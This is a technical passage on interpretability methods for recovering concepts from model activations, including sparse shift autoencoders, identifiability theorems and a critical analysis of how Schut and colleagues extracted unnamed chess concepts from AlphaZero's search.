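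$$2^{-m}\exp\!\left(\frac{m-\mathbf{1}^{\top}R^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\pi}\right).$$

The bound exceeds $2^{-m}$ whenever $\mathbf{1}^{\top}R^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, the sum of all entries of the inverse of $R$, is less than $m$. In the five-step example, that sum is 5/3 and the bound is 0.09, already almost three times $2^{-5} = 1/32$. The constraints that Schut and colleagues took from successive positions in AlphaZero's lines are probably correlated in this way, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent constraints would.

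Steering doesn't single out one direction either. If some change to a layer's activations has no effect on the network's output, adding it to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small changes, where the network behaves almost linearly. For each of five traits, such as politeness, in two language models, they also computed two steering vectors from 50 pairs, one a mean difference and the other a principal component. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on the trait always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The effects could also be similar because neither vector had much effect on the trait, which weakens this evidence.

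### Recovering concepts from pairs that differ in several ways

More data reduces the noise and rules out chance fits, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting directions are the true concepts. Researchers call concepts identifiable if unlimited data would determine them, apart from harmless ambiguities such as their order and scale. The mean difference identifies a concept if nothing else differs consistently between the members of a pair. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues argue this in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) for vectors that steer a model towards truthful answers. But two long trajectories usually differ in several concepts, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

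Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove that such pairs can be enough. Their method is a sparse autoencoder that works on the differences between activations, not on the activations themselves. The theory assumes that activations are a linear function of concepts, so that the difference between the members of a pair is

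$$d = \sum_{k} \delta_k\, a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the direction of concept $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how much that concept changes, which is zero for anything the two members share. The autoencoder turns each difference into a list of estimated changes and rebuilds the difference from the list. Training minimises the rebuilding error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries within a limit, $\beta$.

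The theorem has several conditions:

- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the layer has dimensions.
- The changes are varied enough to span every combination of these concepts.
- For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others.
- When several concepts change together, the amounts vary continuously, with no fixed ratio between them and no restriction to a few values.

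The autoencoder also needs exactly one entry per varying concept, and $\beta$ must equal the true average number of changes. With unlimited data and perfect training, the learned directions then match the true ones, up to order and scale. If there are three concepts, the third condition even allows every pair to change two of them, as long as each concept stays fixed in some pairs.

An example with two concepts shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a third of the pairs change only the first concept, a third change only the second, and a third change both by different amounts. The true directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ need an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 nonzero entries per pair. Now replace $a_2$ with $a_1 + a_2$. The new directions can also rebuild every difference, so the rebuilding error is the same for both solutions. But a pair that changes only the second concept now needs two entries, because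 $a_2 = (a_1 + a_2) - a_1$, so the average rises to (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 5/3, which exceeds the limit of 4/3 and excludes the false solution.

The same case shows why the amounts have to vary. If the two concepts always change by equal amounts when they change together, those pairs need only one entry in the false solution, $a_1 + a_2$. The average then falls back to 4/3, so the false solution ties with the true one.

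### How well the recovery works in practice

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. They scored it by pairing each learned entry with a concept, using the pairing that gives the highest average absolute correlation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. They compared the method with a linear probe that had access to the labels and with several ordinary sparse autoencoders, including Gemma Scope, a public set trained on a large body of text.

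| What varies between the members | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English or French (single words) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Male or female (single words) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French, or English to German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
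| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The results for single words are less informative than they look, because there is nothing to disentangle when only language or only gender varies. The method has a meaningful advantage on the pairs that mix French and German, where the concepts are correlated and Gemma Scope does badly. For sycophancy, refusal and the biographies, a probe with labels does much better. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, the method scored 0.71 to 0.74 on the four sets of word pairs but only 0.43 on sycophancy, where an existing sparse autoencoder scored 0.49.

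These experiments also don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. Each set of word pairs has only 100 to 200 examples, fewer than the layer has dimensions. In the set that varies gender and language, a third of the pairs change only gender, a third change only language and a third change both, and each concept has only two values. In theory this is close to the tied case above, though real words probably differ enough in their activations to break the tie. Training also limits the total size of the entries instead of the number of nonzero ones, because standard training methods can't work with a count.

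In a separate test on the word pairs, recovery depended heavily on the size of the autoencoder. It was 0.99 with one entry per concept, as the theorem requires, but between 0.70 and 0.76 with more entries. Nobody knows how many concepts differ between two chess lines or two agent runs, so the lower range is the more realistic guide to recovery there. Good recovery doesn't necessarily mean good steering, however. Adding the larger autoencoders' vectors to an activation brought it closer to the activation for the intended word than adding the smaller one's did.

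### What other theorems ask for

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) had already studied pairs of images that differ in unknown ways. Their theorem allows an image to depend on factors such as colour and position in any smooth, reversible way, not just linearly. But it requires the factors to be statistically independent, and the number that change must be known and the same for every pair. Each factor must also have some chance of being the only one that stays unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Unlimited data then determines every factor up to order and a relabelling of its values.

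With ten factors, the last condition requires at least five to change in every pair, because otherwise any two pairs hold at least two factors fixed in common. Yet when Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on paired images, recovery was better when fewer factors changed, so the method did best in cases the theorem doesn't cover. It also beat 9,000 models trained without pairs, which fits the group's earlier result that the factors can't be identified from single images without further assumptions. An older method, which needs the changed factor as input, did worse when the input named one factor but several had changed. A researcher who assumes that two trajectories differ only in the intended concept makes the same mistake.

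Rajendran and colleagues need more control over the data. They start from one general dataset and add filtered ones, such as pictures of dark red objects, in which certain concepts stay near chosen values. To recover $n$ concepts, they typically need $n + 2$ datasets, and for any two concepts, some dataset has to fix the first and leave the second free. Because the number of datasets depends only on the concepts of interest, seven can be enough for five concepts in a space of a thousand dimensions, where most earlier theorems would need about a thousand datasets. In synthetic tests with two to four concepts, recovery scores were between 0.86 and 0.98.

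Filtering by concept is practical for colours and anything else somebody can already recognise. It is much less practical for an unnamed idea in a chess program, because nobody knows what to filter for. Unlabelled pairs are more useful there. Unlike Locatello and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues also allow the concepts to be correlated, but they must assume that the network represents every relevant concept as a direction.

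### Concepts that always change together

Suppose that in every pair, the more careful agent also writes the longer text, and that both properties change by the same amount $s$. Let the direction for care be $(1, 0)$ and the direction for length be $(0, 1)$. The difference within each pair is then $s(1, 1)$. In another network, care could be $(0.3, 0.8)$ and length $(0.7, 0.2)$. These also add up to $(1, 1)$, so the differences are the same. Any method that works from these pairs must give the same answer for both networks, so it is wrong about at least one. More pairs of the same kind won't help. Labels won't help either, because the more careful member of each pair is also the longer one.

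If care and length change by separate amounts but still always change together, the differences fill a plane. A researcher can find the plane but not the two directions within it. Sparsity doesn't help, because almost every pair needs two entries whichever directions the researcher chooses. A different assumption could identify the directions. For example, independent component analysis can separate sources that vary independently and don't follow a normal distribution, but care and length are unlikely to vary independently.

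In an intermediate case, length sometimes changes alone but care never does. The pairs that change only length determine the length direction. The care direction remains ambiguous, because adding any multiple of the length direction to it gives another solution that fits equally well and is equally sparse.

This is a serious problem for comparisons of success with failure. If the network represents how well things are going, that concept differs in every pair, because the researcher chose pairs with different outcomes. This breaks the rule that each concept must stay fixed in some pairs, so the direction found for any other concept may contain an unknown amount of "going well". Adding pairs with the same outcome, such as two successful solutions that use different methods, would fix this. The pairs used by He and colleagues and those from AlphaZero's search include no same-outcome pairs.

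### Which assumptions real trajectories break

The theorem allows many concepts to change in each pair, but every concept must stay fixed in some pairs. This sparsity is most plausible just after two trajectories split, before many concepts have had time to change. A researcher could therefore use early steps, but might miss a plan whose effects take longer to appear.

Linear independence fails if more concepts vary than the layer has dimensions, which superposition makes quite possible over a large collection of trajectories. Linearity fails for circular concepts such as the days of the week. The requirement for continuous amounts is also hard to meet, since many properties of a game or a software task have only two values, such as whether a king has castled or whether a test passes. The network may represent such properties by varying degrees, but the theorem assumes this and can't prove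 it.

The autoencoder also takes one difference vector at a time and ignores their order. Shuffling the steps would leave its training data, and therefore the learned directions, unchanged, so it can't learn a plan that is visible only in how the differences develop over several steps. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) proposes a model that includes relations between concepts over time. Its test of steering vectors used pairs of words that differ in gender, number, comparison, tense or negation. Within each group, the concept differences had an average correlation above 0.86, so the learned representation is fairly consistent across word pairs. But word pairs can't test whether the model recovers a concept that takes several steps to unfold.

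## Extracting unnamed concepts from AlphaZero's search

Chess plans take several moves to unfold, and AlphaZero's search supplies pairs of lines that can be compared to find them. Schut and colleagues used such pairs to find directions for concepts that nobody had named. For each of several thousand positions, they looked for a sparse vector along which the program's preferred line scores at least as high as the lines it rejected. They kept the vectors whose concepts another network could learn from examples, then narrowed these to concepts that seemed to be missing from human games.

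### The network and the search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search algorithm. The policy-value network receives a position, the moves that led to it and facts such as whether a king may still castle. It outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Most of the network is a stack of 19 blocks. After block 19, it splits into a value branch (layers 20 to 22) and a policy branch (layers 23 and 24). Layers 19 and 23 each produce 16,384 numbers, 256 for each of the 64 squares.

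The search builds a tree of possible moves and replies, starting from the current position. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis, gives the rule for exploring it. At each position $s$, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found so far after move $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy gives that move, and $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the visits to the position and to the move. $C(s)$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly examined. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages and counts along the path that led there.

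Suppose $C(s) = 1$ and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average value of 0.30, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.38. Move B has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.2 and five visits, so it scores 0.10 + 0.2 × 10/6 = 0.43. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average value. If B's average value stays low, further visits shrink the second term of its score and the search returns to A. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the most visited move.

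The search tree contains both the preferred line and the rejected alternatives, including the positions those alternatives would have led to. The network alone gives a bad move a low probability without computing the positions that would follow.

### Chosen and subpar rollouts

The chosen rollout is the continuation in which each player picks the move with the highest estimated value. A subpar rollout is another path through the same search tree with a lower value or visit count. Schut and colleagues ran the network on the positions along both rollouts and recorded the activations at one layer.

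They ignored pairs in which the two rollouts had similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily. The preprint requires a gap of 0.20 in value, a gap of 10% in visits, or both. On a scale from −1 to 1, a value gap of 0.20 equals a tenth of a point if a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Visit count is a less direct measure of quality, since a line with almost as high a value can get few visits if the policy gave its first move a low probability. A pair that qualifies only on visits may therefore reflect the policy's initial probabilities rather than a real advantage.

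The rollouts in the preprint are 5 or 10 positions deep. One variant compares every position, and the other compares every second position, for concepts that matter only to the player carrying out the plan. Offering both makes sense because AlphaZero estimates each value from the point of view of the player to move. A position that is good for White has a positive value on White's turn and a negative one on Black's, and the network may represent other concepts in the same alternating way. At depth 5, comparing every second position leaves only two or three comparisons per pair of rollouts.

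To get more comparisons, Schut and colleagues also used subpar rollouts that branch off from the chosen rollout at later positions. Suppose two subpar rollouts expose the king, but only the first also loses a pawn. A direction for king safety then fits both comparisons, while one for material fits only the first. In the journal version, the last branch starts five steps before the end, so every subpar rollout has at least five positions of its own. At depth 10, the branches start at steps 0 to 5 and give 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 45 comparisons. At depth 5, the only branch is the one at the start.

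The 45 comparisons are far from independent, because at each step from step 6 on, six of them use the same chosen position, one for each subpar rollout. Adding more subpar rollouts also can't remove a peculiarity of the chosen rollout. If the players exchange queens only in the chosen rollout, the exchange contributes to the difference in every comparison after that point.

### The smallest vector that fits

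For each starting position, Schut and colleagues look for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t\le T,\; j\le \tilde T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation at step $t$ of the chosen rollout, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at step $t$ of the subpar rollout that branches off at step $j$. $T$ is the depth, and $\tilde T = T-5$ is the latest branching point. The L1 norm, $\|v\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it tends to set most entries to zero. The group defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and uses this sparsity to leave out anything irrelevant. The problem is also convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

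As printed, however, the problem has a useless solution, $v = 0$. Both sides of every inequality are then 0, so all the inequalities hold, and no other vector has such a small norm. The preprint, the main text of the journal article and the chess chapter of Schut's thesis all print the problem this way. The group must have excluded the zero vector somehow, because the vectors it found failed on some test positions with labelled concepts, and the zero vector would have passed on all of them. The printed equations don't show how, and AlphaZero's code is proprietary.

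The standard remedy is a margin, which requires the chosen rollout to score higher by at least 1:

$$v\cdot\left(z_t^{+}-z_{t,j}^{-}\right)\ge 1.$$

The margin of 1 is arbitrary, since doubling it only doubles the vector. The margin can apply only after the two rollouts separate, because their activations are identical before then and the inequality would reduce to 0 ≥ 1.

In the earlier example, the differences are $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, -1, 1)$, where the first coordinate is the concept and the others are noise. With a margin of 1, the smallest vector is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, and its dot product with each difference is exactly 1. Its third coordinate is zero, while the mean difference, $(2, 0, 0.5)$, and the first principal component, $(0.96, -0.04, 0.26)$, both have a nonzero third coordinate.

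Sparsity can also discard the concept and keep a confound. Suppose a fourth coordinate represents how well the game is going and differs by 3 in both comparisons. The differences are now $(2, 1, 0, 3)$ and $(2, -1, 1, 3)$, and the smallest vector is $(0, 0, 0, 1/3)$. The fourth coordinate meets the margin with a smaller weight because its difference is larger, so the concept gets no weight. The mean difference would at least include the concept along with the confound.

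This is a realistic worry for layer 19, which feeds the value branch and so must contain information about who is winning. The later branches give some protection because the opponent is to move at odd-numbered steps, and a subpar rollout that starts with the opponent's mistake is usually better for the first player than the chosen rollout. A direction for "the first player is winning" then fails the inequality. But the same inequality can exclude a genuine concept, such as an attack that becomes stronger when the opponent defends badly. Neither effect occurs in a one-player problem at depth 5, because its only branch starts with the first player's own choice.

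A fixed margin can also put weight on incidental features when a concept grows during the line. Suppose the concept is in the first coordinate and the differences at two steps are $(0.2, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$. The margin requires a score of at least 1 even at the early step, where the concept has barely appeared, so the smallest vector is $(0.5, 0.9)$, which is mostly the incidental second coordinate. A researcher could instead keep the printed inequalities and require an average score of 1 across the steps. The smallest vector is then about $(0.91, 0)$, which contains only the concept. This would also agree better with Schut's remark that a concept need not be equally important at every position in a line.

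### Plans that prevent something

For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality so that the concept scores higher in the subpar rollout.

If $v$ solves the original problem, $-v$ solves the problem with every inequality reversed and has the same norm. A researcher therefore can't use the optimisation to distinguish a plan to make the king safer from a plan to keep the king out of danger. This matters when one problem combines several positions. If AlphaZero increases a concept in one position and prevents it in another, the inequalities for the two positions need opposite signs, and a researcher who doesn't yet know the concept has no obvious way to choose them.

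Like the Sparse Shift Autoencoder, the optimisation ignores the order of the steps. It searches for a direction along which activations stay higher throughout the chosen line, whether or not they rise as the plan progresses. A lasting advantage, such as an extra bishop, could therefore meet this condition as well as a manoeuvre could.

### Where the candidates come from

Schut and colleagues applied the method to AlphaZero's own games. With fixed hardware, the trained program always plays the same game from the same start, so they began from a range of standard openings and generated 1,308 games. They then compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training whose Elo chess ratings differed by 75 points, which gives the stronger version an expected score of 0.61 points per game. They kept positions where the two versions' policies preferred different moves and, according to the thesis,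 where the disagreement also changed the stronger version's evaluation. This left 3,974 positions, and they looked for a concept in each.

The idea is that such positions are likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late, after it had passed the level of the best human players. But some disagreements may arise because two moves are almost equally good, or because the weaker version happens to choose the better one. Comparing versions also only selects the positions. The vector comes from the difference between chosen and subpar rollouts, which may involve an idea that both versions had already learned.

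Because each position has its own optimisation problem, a vector has to satisfy at most about 45 inequalities in a space of 16,384 dimensions. With so few inequalities, some vector will almost always fit, whatever the labels. If the inequalities include a margin, there is always a smallest vector with no more non-zero entries than there are inequalities. Finding a vector with only 45 non-zero entries out of 16,384 is therefore unremarkable, because it would be just as sparse if the labels were random.

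A concept has to apply to other positions, so Schut and colleagues look for prototypes, positions where the chosen rollout scores at least as high as a subpar one at every step. In one prototype from the journal article, most players would continue attacking on the kingside by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The group describes the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warns that any such label oversimplifies it.

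Finding prototypes is weak evidence for a concept by itself, because a random direction can have many too. Schut searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for prototypes. In the earlier example with five correlated steps, a random direction had a one-in-six chance of fitting all five, and at that rate it would yield about 5,000 prototypes from these positions. The teaching filter attempts a stronger test by trying to measure whether prototypes of the same concept share something a student can learn.

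### Does a higher rank mean new knowledge?

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with games by human grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each group through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of linearly independent directions they span. If every activation were a mixture of the same three vectors, for example, the rank would be 3.

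| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than human games at layer 19 and 227 more at layer 23, or about 5% and 3.5%. The group used rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, so it looked for new concepts in these two layers. It rejected the explanation that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions because they tend to be longer, since the raw inputs from AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than those from human games.

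But two sets of inputs with the same rank can contain different combinations of features. Let $a$ be 1 if White has a bishop on g5, and let $b$ be 1 if Black has a pawn on h6. In the first set of games, each feature occurs but never with the other, so the inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The second set also contains $(1, 1)$. Both sets have rank 2. Now suppose the network adds a third value, from a neuron that is active only when both features are present. The activations for the first set are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, which still have rank 2. The activations for the second set also include $(1, 1, 1)$, so they have rank 3, even though the network is the same.

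A few unusual positions could also produce the gap. Each position can raise the rank by at most one, so as few as 412 of them, or 2.4% of the sample, could account for the whole difference at layer 19. The article gives a single rank for each group at each layer. Comparing two separate samples of human games would show how much the rank varies by chance, and matching positions by opening, stage of the game and number of pieces would remove some obvious confounds.

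The rank comparison doesn't directly measure what people know, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network. The human set only shows how that network represents positions from human games. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely get to use it, so the corresponding direction could be missing from their games. A position from a human game could also contain an idea that AlphaZero recognises but both players missed. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that AlphaZero's sample of positions produced activations in some directions that the human sample didn't cover.

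Results from another chess network give some independent support for looking in late layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level transformer (the type of network used in language models) with 270 million parameters. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may represent familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read. The pattern may not hold in AlphaZero, where Schut and colleagues could still read many labelled human concepts from layers 19 and 23.

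### The novelty filter

The novelty filter uses the same two sets of games to judge each concept vector separately. Schut and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to find the main directions in each set of activations. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from the first $k$ human directions, $u_i^{h}$, and from the first $k$ AlphaZero directions, $u_i^{a}$. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

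$$\min_{\beta}\left\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\right\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\left\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\right\|^2.$$

In two dimensions, suppose the main human direction is $(1, 0)$, the main AlphaZero direction is $(0, 1)$ and the concept vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $k = 1$, the human direction recovers only the first coordinate, leaving an error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The AlphaZero direction leaves an error of $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The score is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$, which is positive, so the concept counts as closer to AlphaZero's games.

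AlphaZero's games have the higher rank, so using every available direction would favour them. The group therefore used the same number of directions, $k$, on each side, calculated the score for various values of $k$, and kept a concept only if the score was positive every time. The teaching filter had already removed 97.6% of the candidates, and this one removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every thousand.

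A random direction would pass the novelty filter at most half the time, because it is equally likely to lie closer to either set of main directions. The actual pass rate is 73%, so the vectors do tend to lie closer to AlphaZero's directions. But the vectors were learned from AlphaZero's games, so their non-zero entries belong to neurons whose activations differ between lines in those games. This alone could make AlphaZero's directions better at rebuilding them. A useful control would be to learn vectors for familiar concepts, such as control of space, from the same positions. If those passed about as often, the filter would mostly be detecting which games a vector was learned from.

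The novelty score also depends on how prominent a direction is in each set of games, so an idea people already know could score high. Strong players all know about queen sacrifices but rarely play them. If AlphaZero sacrificed its queen more often than grandmasters do, a vector for queen sacrifices could get a high novelty score.

Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective. A complex concept will usually be related to known ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage, and describing it in words will make it sound familiar. They argue that it can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. This standard is reasonable, but neither the rank nor the novelty score tests it directly, because both compare collections of positions and don't measure how people understand them.

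### Plans that combine several concepts

The group acknowledges that it looked only for linear, sparse vectors and for a single concept behind each plan. The method can therefore miss a concept that the network represents as a curve or a circle. Sparsity also makes the result depend on individual neurons, because the L1 norm counts each neuron's weight separately. Suppose AlphaZero spreads a concept evenly over 100 neurons, so that each of them shifts by 1. A weight of 1 on any one of these neurons meets the margin, and so does a weight of 0.01 on all of them. Both vectors have an L1 norm of 1, so the optimisation does not favour the one that represents the whole concept. Small differences in noise will determine which vector it selects, and if that vector uses a single neuron, the neuron may take part in several unrelated concepts.

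The assumption that each plan involves a single concept is probably the hardest to defend in chess. Suppose a plan first gains space and then uses it to attack the king. If the first coordinate represents space and the second represents the attack, the chosen line might differ from a subpar one by $(2, 0)$ at an early step and $(0, 2)$ at a later one. With a margin of 1, the smallest vector that fits both steps is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which mixes the two concepts because neither fits both steps alone. Adding more subpar branches won't separate the concepts if the same sequence distinguishes the chosen line each time. To separate them, a researcher would need other positions in which AlphaZero gains space without attacking, or attacks without gaining space first.

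## Comparing extracted chess features with known concepts

A vector for an unnamed concept can't be checked against a known answer, so Schut and colleagues also tried their sparse optimisation on concepts that chess players already have names for.

### AlphaZero on labelled concepts

Each vector was fitted to some of the labelled pairs and then tested on how often it ranked new pairs correctly. A ranking counted as correct if the positive member scored at least as high as the negative one. Only two of the four sets of concepts compare rollouts.

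| Concepts | Positive member | Negative member | Type of pair | Score at layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Position with the piece | Same position, piece removed | Single positions | 0.99 |
| Stockfish terms | Position in the top 5% for the term | Random position from the rest | Single positions | 0.76 |
| Strategic puzzles | AlphaZero's chosen rollout | Subpar rollout | Rollouts | 0.92 |
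| Openings | AlphaZero's chosen rollout | Subpar rollout | Rollouts | 1.00 |

The score for pieces suggests that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence that the method can find plans. AlphaZero receives the location of every piece as input, so this information is certainly available. A vector for the total number of pieces would also pass the test, because the positive member of each pair always has one more piece. Testing the bishop vector on positions that had lost a knight would have ruled this out.

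The close matching probably also explains why the method needed so little data. Vectors found from about 10 examples of a piece often ranked new pairs nearly as well as vectors found from the full set. Removing a bishop changes the same part of the input every time, so a few pairs are enough to find the direction.

The chess engine Stockfish 8 evaluated positions with a formula made of hand-written terms such as mobility, king safety and threats. Most terms have a version for White, one for Black and one for the difference between them, and each version has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a blend of the two. The average score of 0.76 covers 96 of these values, with individual scores ranging from 0.0 to 1.0. Mobility scores 1.0 at layer 19 for either side on all three values, while the term for Black's knights scores 0.9 in the middlegame and 0.0 in the endgame.

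White's blended king-safety term scores 0.0 at layer 19 but 1.0 at the three later layers the group tested. Those layers compute their activations from layer 19, so the information must have been there in some form. The zero therefore more likely comes from a badly fitted vector than from missing information in AlphaZero.

Six of the scores may not measure a concept. At each layer tested, all six versions of the endgame values for queens and for space have identical scores (0.3 at layer 19), although the two terms have little in common. This could happen if these values never varied between positions, which would make the "top 5%" arbitrary. Without the six scores, the average rises slightly, to 0.79.

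Among the remaining terms, the 50 for White or Black alone average 0.89, while the 37 differences between the two sides average 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. The stage of the game may explain this gap. Both sides tend to have more mobility and more threats when many pieces are on the board, so a vector for "middlegame" could pass the test for White's mobility without representing anything specific to White. AlphaZero clearly represents the stage of the game, since Stockfish's measure of it scores 1.0 at every layer tested. Subtracting Black's mobility from White's removes most of this shared part, leaving the harder task of distinguishing which side has more mobility.

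Another possible reason is that AlphaZero's point of view alternates between the players, so no single direction fits White's advantage on both players' turns unless the network also keeps track of colour.

### What the rollout tests add

The test on strategic puzzles is more relevant because it uses the same kind of comparison as the search for unnamed concepts. The puzzles come from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each theme, such as knight outposts or open files. Schut and colleagues used 14 of its 15 themes. They ran AlphaZero's search from each puzzle and compared the chosen rollout with a subpar one to a depth of five positions. For each theme, they fitted one vector to most of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

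The results on these held-out puzzles are good for every theme. The 14 individual scores at layer 19 average about 0.99, which is higher than the 0.92 in the summary, and the difference is too large to be due to rounding.

But a vector could pass this test without representing the theme. For every puzzle, the group chose a subpar rollout whose estimated value was at least 0.20 worse. A vector that represented only how well the game was going would rank most of these pairs correctly, whether the theme was knight outposts or open files. This could also explain why 10 to 25 puzzles were enough for nearly full accuracy, since a signal that all the puzzles share is easy to find. Amplifying a theme's vector can improve AlphaZero's play on that theme's puzzles, but a vector for good moves in general might do the same.

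A direct check would be to score the vector for knight outposts on the puzzles about open files. If it did as well there as on its own theme, it would not be specific to outposts. The openings need the same check, because their perfect score also comes from comparing better rollouts with worse ones. Schut and colleagues report how well each vector does on its own theme but not on the others.

### Linking new concepts to named ones

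Schut and colleagues also used the labelled vectors to get some idea of what an unnamed concept might be about. They looked for named concepts that tend to score high or low in the same positions as the unnamed one. They scored thousands of positions for every concept, then predicted each concept's scores from the scores of all the others. If another concept made a statistically significant contribution at the 5% level, they drew an arrow from it to the predicted concept. They included only named concepts whose vectors had ranked more than 90% of the test pairs correctly.

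One discovered concept covers the plan in which AlphaZero provokes a weakness in front of the enemy king and then makes a long-term queen sacrifice. Its strongest links are to space and recapturing. Another discovered concept covers playing for space while a pawn down, and has a negative link to king safety. This fits the puzzles, where AlphaZero advances the pawns in front of its own king or leaves the king in the centre.

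These links are useful as hints, but it is hard to see what result would have counted against them. The graph contains 29% of all possible arrows, so an average concept has arrows to more than 200 others, and a chess expert can probably make sense of some of them whatever the concept is. In the first example, the arrow from the discovered concept to space is positive and the arrow back is negative. Schut and colleagues interpret both as support: the plan increases space, and it can do so more when space is scarce. If both signs had been reversed, they could probably have found an equally plausible explanation.

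Before fitting the graph, the group removed 580 of 1,371 concepts because their scores correlated above 0.99 with those of another concept. Some of these were presumably near-duplicates, such as the middlegame and blended versions of one Stockfish term. But if many were discovered concepts, AlphaZero's search yielded far fewer distinct ideas than vectors, as we would expect if many of the vectors partly represent "going well".

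### A sparse autoencoder for pairs of lines

Fitting a separate vector to each position makes it hard to tell which vectors represent the same concept. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) instead trained a single dictionary of features on many pairs of lines. Poupart studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero.

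Each input to the autoencoder joins an activation from the root, the position where the lines begin, with an activation from a later position. The positive and negative inputs share the same root, but the later position comes from the preferred line in the positive input and from the same depth in another line in the negative input. The autoencoder turns each input into a list of features with two parts. The common features, $c$, are supposed to describe what the two inputs share, and the differing features, $d$, are supposed to describe how they differ.

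Training combines several penalties. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the first covers rebuilding errors and the number and strength of active features:

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|\,\|w_i\|_2.$$

Here $h$ is the input, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version, $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its vector in the dictionary. Multiplying by the length of $w_i$ prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty just by making every feature ten times weaker and every dictionary vector ten times longer.

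The contrastive penalty compares the two inputs in a pair:

$$\|c^{+}-c^{-}\|_1+\|d^{+}\odot d^{-}\|_1.$$

The first part grows when the common features differ between the inputs. In the second part, $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so a differing feature adds to this part only if it is active in both inputs. For example, suppose the common features are (4, 1) and (4, 0), and the differing features are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The first part is 1 because the second entries of the common features differ by 1. The second part is also 1 because only the third differing feature is active in both inputs.

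The common features could avoid their part of the penalty by always being zero. To prevent this, a further rebuilding penalty requires them to reproduce the root's activation without help from the differing features. The last penalty trains a linear probe to tell from the differing features whether an input came from the preferred line:

$$-\log p(d^{+})-\log\bigl(1-p(d^{-})\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "preferred". This pushes the differing features to carry information about which line the network favours.

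The overlap penalty works better for concepts that are either present or absent than for concepts that come in degrees. If a feature for king safety is 3 in the preferred line and 1 in the other, their product is 3, so the autoencoder is penalized for representing the concept accurately. Subtraction would give a difference of 2. The autoencoder can avoid the penalty by using one feature for "very safe" and another for "slightly safe", but then the dictionary has two features for one concept.

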